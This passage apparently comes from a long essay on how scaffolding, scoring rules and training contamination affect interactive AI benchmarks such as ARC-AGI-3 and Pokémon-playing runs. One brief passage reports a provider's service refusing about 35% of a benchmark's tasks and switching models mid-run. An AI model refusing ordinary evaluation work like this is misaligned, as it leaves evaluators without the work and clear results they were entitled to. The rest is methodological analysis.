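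Small differences near 100% can still be due to chance. Failing one of the 55 Semi-Private games completely lowers the score by 1.8 points, more than the difference between Astra's 99.9% and 98.4% with the adapter. The 99.9% is also the highest of six adapter scores, which average 98.3%, so a repeat would probably score a little lower.

A single run is much less informative about any one game. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the same harness scored 4.76% on R11L with one combination of model and reasoning effort, and 47.62%, 85.93% and 100% with the other three. The low score seems to have come from the agent getting stuck on a bad idea in that attempt. In a discarded run, an agent took 1,008 actions to finish the first level of SK48, where the human baseline is 61. An official run would have stopped at 305 actions and scored zero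 for the game.

### Runs that fail for technical reasons

Some runs end because a provider's service fails, not because the model does. ARC Prize says that timeouts are more common at high reasoning effort. It has dealt with incomplete results in different ways:

- A note on the leaderboard of ARC Prize says that it marked the remaining tasks as incorrect when a model couldn't produce full results.
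- The same page warns that scores labelled "preview" are unofficial and may come from incomplete testing.
- The current policy allows ARC Prize to leave out a reasoning level that it can't complete reliably, as long as it explains why.

ARC Prize's *analyzing o3 with arc agi* reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned no answer at high reasoning effort. ARC Prize therefore published the partial results but kept them off the leaderboard.

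Whether games stopped by a service failure are counted as zero or dropped can change a score considerably. Suppose a model would average 60%, but service failures stop a tenth of its games. Counting those games as zero lowers its score to about 54%. Dropping them keeps it near 60% only if the missing games are typical. Long games give a service more chances to fail, and if they are also the hardest, dropping them makes the model look better than it is.

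Rerunning a game also introduces chance. *When the harness decides success* (2026) lists every attempt by several agent configurations, including three by the same configuration on FT09. The first two ended in errors at 28.57% and 71.43%, and the third ran out of actions at 18.06%. The study's original rules counted the second attempt, but a later rule replaced it with the third, so the official result for that game could be 71% or 18% depending on the rule. ARC Prize's policy doesn't specify when it restarts a game after a failure. One such case would change an average over 55 games by only about a point, but a long outage could affect many games at once.

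### What remains hidden inside the model

The best evidence that a commercial model had been prepared for ARC puzzles came from its reasoning, not from any check on its harness. In a test on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour numbering unprompted. ARC Prize noticed the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". Someone guessing two different colours at random from the ten would have a 1 in 90 chance of matching both numbers correctly.

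That doesn't prove Google trained the model on millions of generated puzzles, because the colour code also appears in public discussions and software. ARC Prize acknowledges that the exposure could have been accidental. The example also involves the older static puzzles, so it isn't evidence that anyone has trained a model on imitations of ARC-AGI-3 games.

Evidence like this may be harder to find in the highest-scoring runs. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's private reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read, so no one at ARC Prize would notice a similar slip in that reasoning unless the model repeated it in a visible reply.

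Sometimes the developer discloses what it trained a model on. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet noted that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1 before it scored 75.7% on the Semi-Private puzzles. This broke no rule, because the public set was meant for training, but readers needed to know it to judge how unfamiliar the puzzles were to the model, and no replay or scorecard would have shown it.

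Testers can't always be sure which model they are testing, either. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators ran Claude Fable 5 on another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Anthropic's service refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The evaluators could report the mixed results separately because the service recorded the switch, though in a separate log event instead of in the reply. If a provider ran a code interpreter or a second model without logging it, ARC Prize would see only an ordinary-looking list of moves.

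## How other interactive benchmarks treat the harness

ARC Prize now reports ARC-AGI-3 scores under two labelled harnesses. Most other interactive tests run every model in the same harness, rank each harness and model together as one system, or run each model with and without some added software. Public attempts to complete Pokémon games with language models did none of these, but people still compared the results.

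### Pokémon with a different harness for each model

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical role-playing games from the 1990s. The player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles, trains creatures for turn-based battles, and must finally beat a series of expert trainers. In early 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempt at Red. An independent engineer then had Google's Gemini play Blue, and another stream used OpenAI's GPT models.

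The models of the time could barely read the games' coarse graphics, so the builders gave them other information, much of it from the memory of the emulator running the game. *The PokéAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares the three harnesses as they stood around mid-2025.

| Model | Information besides the screen | Help with navigation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Location, walkable tiles, state of the team | Pathfinding tool | Summaries in files, knowledge base |
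| GPT | Location, state of the team, money, tile colours | Minimap that the model built | Goal tracker, notepad |
| Gemini | Positions of objects, tile properties, passable tiles | Pathfinding agent, code, tools that the model wrote | Notepad, map markers |

Gemini had the most help. Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), the project's own description, lists a grid drawn over each screenshot, a text map that filled in as Gemini explored, and helper agents for planning routes and solving boulder puzzles. Another agent criticised Gemini's play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next. The developer also kept changing the software during the first run, and once told Gemini it had to talk to a particular character twice to get a key.

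Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, a year before any Claude model finished Pokémon Red. The engineer behind the Gemini runs asked viewers not to treat them as a benchmark and said the aim was to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

Step counts from different Pokémon projects are hard to compare. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives 6,470 steps for GPT-5 and 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier o3. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon* gives 106,505 for Gemini's first run and 48,854 for a Claude run that was still going. Karten and colleagues point out that the projects counted "steps", "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions. If one harness lets a model press ten buttons per step and another allows only one, the first model can finish in far fewer steps without playing any better.

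Claude's harness changed too. Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026, after Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had got stuck in a cave late in the game where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Hershey had added a tool for zooming in on the screen and another for saving screenshots. The zoom tool seems to be a response to the switches, but Opus 4.7 could see them without it, so better vision probably mattered more than the tool.

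Hershey also let Opus 4.7 queue more button presses in one step. One commenter on the article suspected Opus 4.7 would look slower than Opus 4.6 if someone counted button presses instead of steps. Hershey had also removed some earlier aids, including a critic model and hints about the graphics. Nobody seems to have run the older models in the newer harness, so it's unclear how much each change helped. A full game takes hundreds of hours, and according to *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokemon*, each stream's developer had free access to only one company's models.

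### One harness for every model

The PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was partly an attempt to fix this. Its Speedrunning Track uses Pokémon Emerald and ends at the first gym, after 15 milestones. Agents receive the screen and a few facts about their team, such as levels and health. Rankings depend first on milestones reached and then on time. The game keeps running while the model generates its next action, whereas the streams paused it.

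The organisers ran five models in their own harness, which had a pathfinder and helper agents for battles and puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash finished in 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as the Gemini runs. The average human player took 1 hour 22 minutes.

This compares the models much better than the streams do, because Gemini no longer has a map that Claude lacks. But it can't show how fast Claude would be in a harness designed for it. The real-time clock also favours models that reply quickly. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions, so Pro arguably played better.

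A harness can give one company's models an advantage if its builders develop it mainly with those models. Google DeepMind helped fund the PokéAgent Challenge, and participants received Gemini credits. Readers would need to know which models the organisers used while tuning their harness to judge whether it favours Gemini, since the funding and credits alone don't show that it does.

A shared harness is more convincing for comparing two generations of one company's models, which tend to behave similarly. Karten reports that Gemini 3 Pro reached early milestones in Pokémon Crystal in about half the turns that Gemini 2.5 Pro needed with the same harness, and with about 60% fewer tokens. The gap was largest in a lighthouse where the player must fall through a pit to progress. Gemini 3 Pro at first avoided the pits as dangerous, then tried one after it ran out of safer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro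 kept repeating bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to earn the next badge.

If the shared harness gives too little help, every model fails and the benchmark can't rank them. VideoGameBench gives models only raw screenshots and button presses, with the game running in real time. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post by qingze, cites a best result of 0.48% of games completed. ARC-AGI-3 had the same problem at launch.

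A company can also use its own product as the fixed harness, so the results are directly useful to its customers. CursorBench 3.2 tests models inside the coding tool Cursor. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Claude Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32. A Cursor user can reasonably conclude that the extra half point isn't worth about twice the price, but the results may not hold in another tool.

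### Ranking harness and model together

In the competition itself, PokéAgent teams could bring their own systems. The organisers describe each system by its inputs, tools, memory, any extra training, and how it gets feedback on its play. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries in the Speedrunning Track reached all 15 milestones.

The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes 13 seconds. The team had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. It then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning. Heatz used the language model only before the timed run, so the winning time is very weak evidence of how well that model plays.

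The fastest entry in which a language model played the game took 1 hour 29 minutes, almost an hour less than the organisers' best average. This suggests that the organisers' harness could be much improved, though the entry's team may also have used a different model.

A ranking like this is useful for choosing a complete system but doesn't show why one system beats another. Finding that out requires running the same models in several harnesses. The organisers did some of this by testing the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which had access to the game's standard tools, including pathfinding. The agents lost track of their progress over thousands of decisions, although the same underlying models succeeded in the organisers' harness. That is good evidence that the harness mattered. Comparing Claude Code with Codex, however, would normally change both the model and the harness.

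Teams can gain an advantage by preparing for the exact route, because the game and its milestones are public. The two fastest teams both used reinforcement learning, and neither had to show that its agent could play another game. The ranking also depends on the metric. The team Deepest came fifth by time but finished in 649 actions, compared with 1,608 for Heatz.

### Each model with and without the additions

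Running each model both ways shows what the added software contributes. Karten's Continual Harness experiments did this with three sizes of Gemini 3 on Pokémon Red and Emerald. In the minimal condition, the model received the screen, a text map of the visible area, a generic prompt and the buttons. Continual Harness started from the same interface, with no hand-made tools, and built the rest during play:

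1. The model plays for a set number of steps.
2. A separate call to the same model reads the recent play and looks for failures, such as walking in circles or tools that stopped working.
3. That call edits the prompt, the helper agents, the saved routines and the memory.
4. The model continues from the same point in the game with the edited harness.

These are the median results on Emerald, measured as the share of 31 milestones reached by the end of the third gym and the cost of the run.

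| Gemini 3 model | Minimal harness | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98%, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3–13%, similar or higher cost |

The largest model did the same work for about 40% less money. The smallest did worse with every version of the added software, probably because it couldn't use the components well. Averaging across the three models would hide both results. The Flash row also slightly overstates the method's benefit, because that version began with a harness saved from an earlier successful run. When Flash started from scratch, its results varied more.

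Karten also tested a hand-built expert harness with a pathfinder, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. Continual Harness closed more than half of the gap in button presses between the minimal and expert harnesses. At first, the best navigation routines that Gemini Pro wrote for itself produced routes almost 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10%. Most of the remaining gap was in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles, where the expert harness still had better tools.

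Comparisons of scores with and without a harness depend on what the "without" condition includes. Karten and colleagues report that leading models complete effectively 0% of the PokéAgent route without a harness. Yet in the minimal condition, Gemini Pro reached 98% of the milestones on a longer route through the same game. The text map probably explains much of the difference. The software builds it from emulator memory, and it shows walls, people and walkable tiles, including a few tiles just beyond the edge of the screen. The game also advanced by a fixed amount per decision instead of running while the model generated its response. Both baselines are reasonable, but the same tools would appear to add far more value when compared with the 0% baseline than with the 98% one.

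DiG-bench, released in August 2026, is a set of text games with hidden rules and few lives. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on its 21 public games with a basic harness and with Schema, their simulator harness from the ARC-AGI-3 tests.

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| medium | 11 games won | 19 games won |
| high | 16 | 20 |
| max | 19 | 21 |

At medium effort, Schema also reduced lives lost from 96 to 34. Its advantage shrank from eight games to two as Astra reasoned more, but the last row may understate the gain because no system can win more than 21 games. Like PRO-LONG's gains in NetHack, these results weaken ARC Prize's claim that custom harnesses don't help in other domains. DiG-bench's creators had found that existing agent harnesses helped only a little, so not just any extra software would have produced Schema's gain.

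A small gain from a harness may mean either that the harness is useless or that the model already does the same work itself. Builders who run their own comparisons can make a harness look better by choosing a weak baseline or reporting only the version that scored best.

Misleading results can also happen by accident. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes models that edit their own harnesses while the model, the scoring and the test procedure stay fixed. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The method's rule for accepting edits keeps performance on held-out tasks from falling. If that rule uses scores from those tasks, they are no longer held out.

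### Playing from the screen alone

By 2026 models could finish Pokémon games with much less help. Gemini finished Blue around March without the minimap, the ready-made helper agents or the data on passable tiles, although it could still write Python to navigate. In June Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots with "no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information" (*Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*). In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness.

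These runs address the main complaint about the earlier ones, because the models no longer needed software to read the screen for them. They still don't allow a comparison between Fable 5 and Sol, because Anthropic published no step count, cost, number of attempts or code, and OpenAI mentions its result in a single sentence.

The labels are also unreliable. qingze examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some labeled as using only the screen also put coordinates from the emulator's memory into the prompt.

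To check Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 can play without maps or game data, qingze built a harness that gave the model one screenshot per turn, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. Every 20 turns, the model summarised the history and the software discarded the old images. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This was one run and covered only the start of the game, but it supports the claim.

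Fable 5 evidently also got help from its training data, where it had learned much of the game's plot. In its reasoning logs, at turn 78, it noted that it should collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city, although the game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. The prompt had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games, but no change to the harness could remove that knowledge.

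qingze then ran the same model and harness on a fan-made game about Team Rocket, the villains of the original. The game came out in January 2026, and there was probably little or nothing about it in Fable 5's training data. qingze, in *The Brave Wanderer*, compares 2,000 turns of each game.

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
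| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Uses of "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |

In the fan-made game, Fable 5 recognised a healing centre but walked past it, and couldn't find it again when a quest sent it there hours later. It still learned some of the rules, such as which colour of water it could cross, and kept a list of dead ends.

The missing background knowledge probably explains part of the drop in progress, but the fan-made game also has harder mazes, and each game was played only once. As a cleaner test, qingze proposes rearranging FireRed's map without changing the graphics or rules. A model relying on remembered geography would then go the wrong way, while one reading the screen should do about as well as before.
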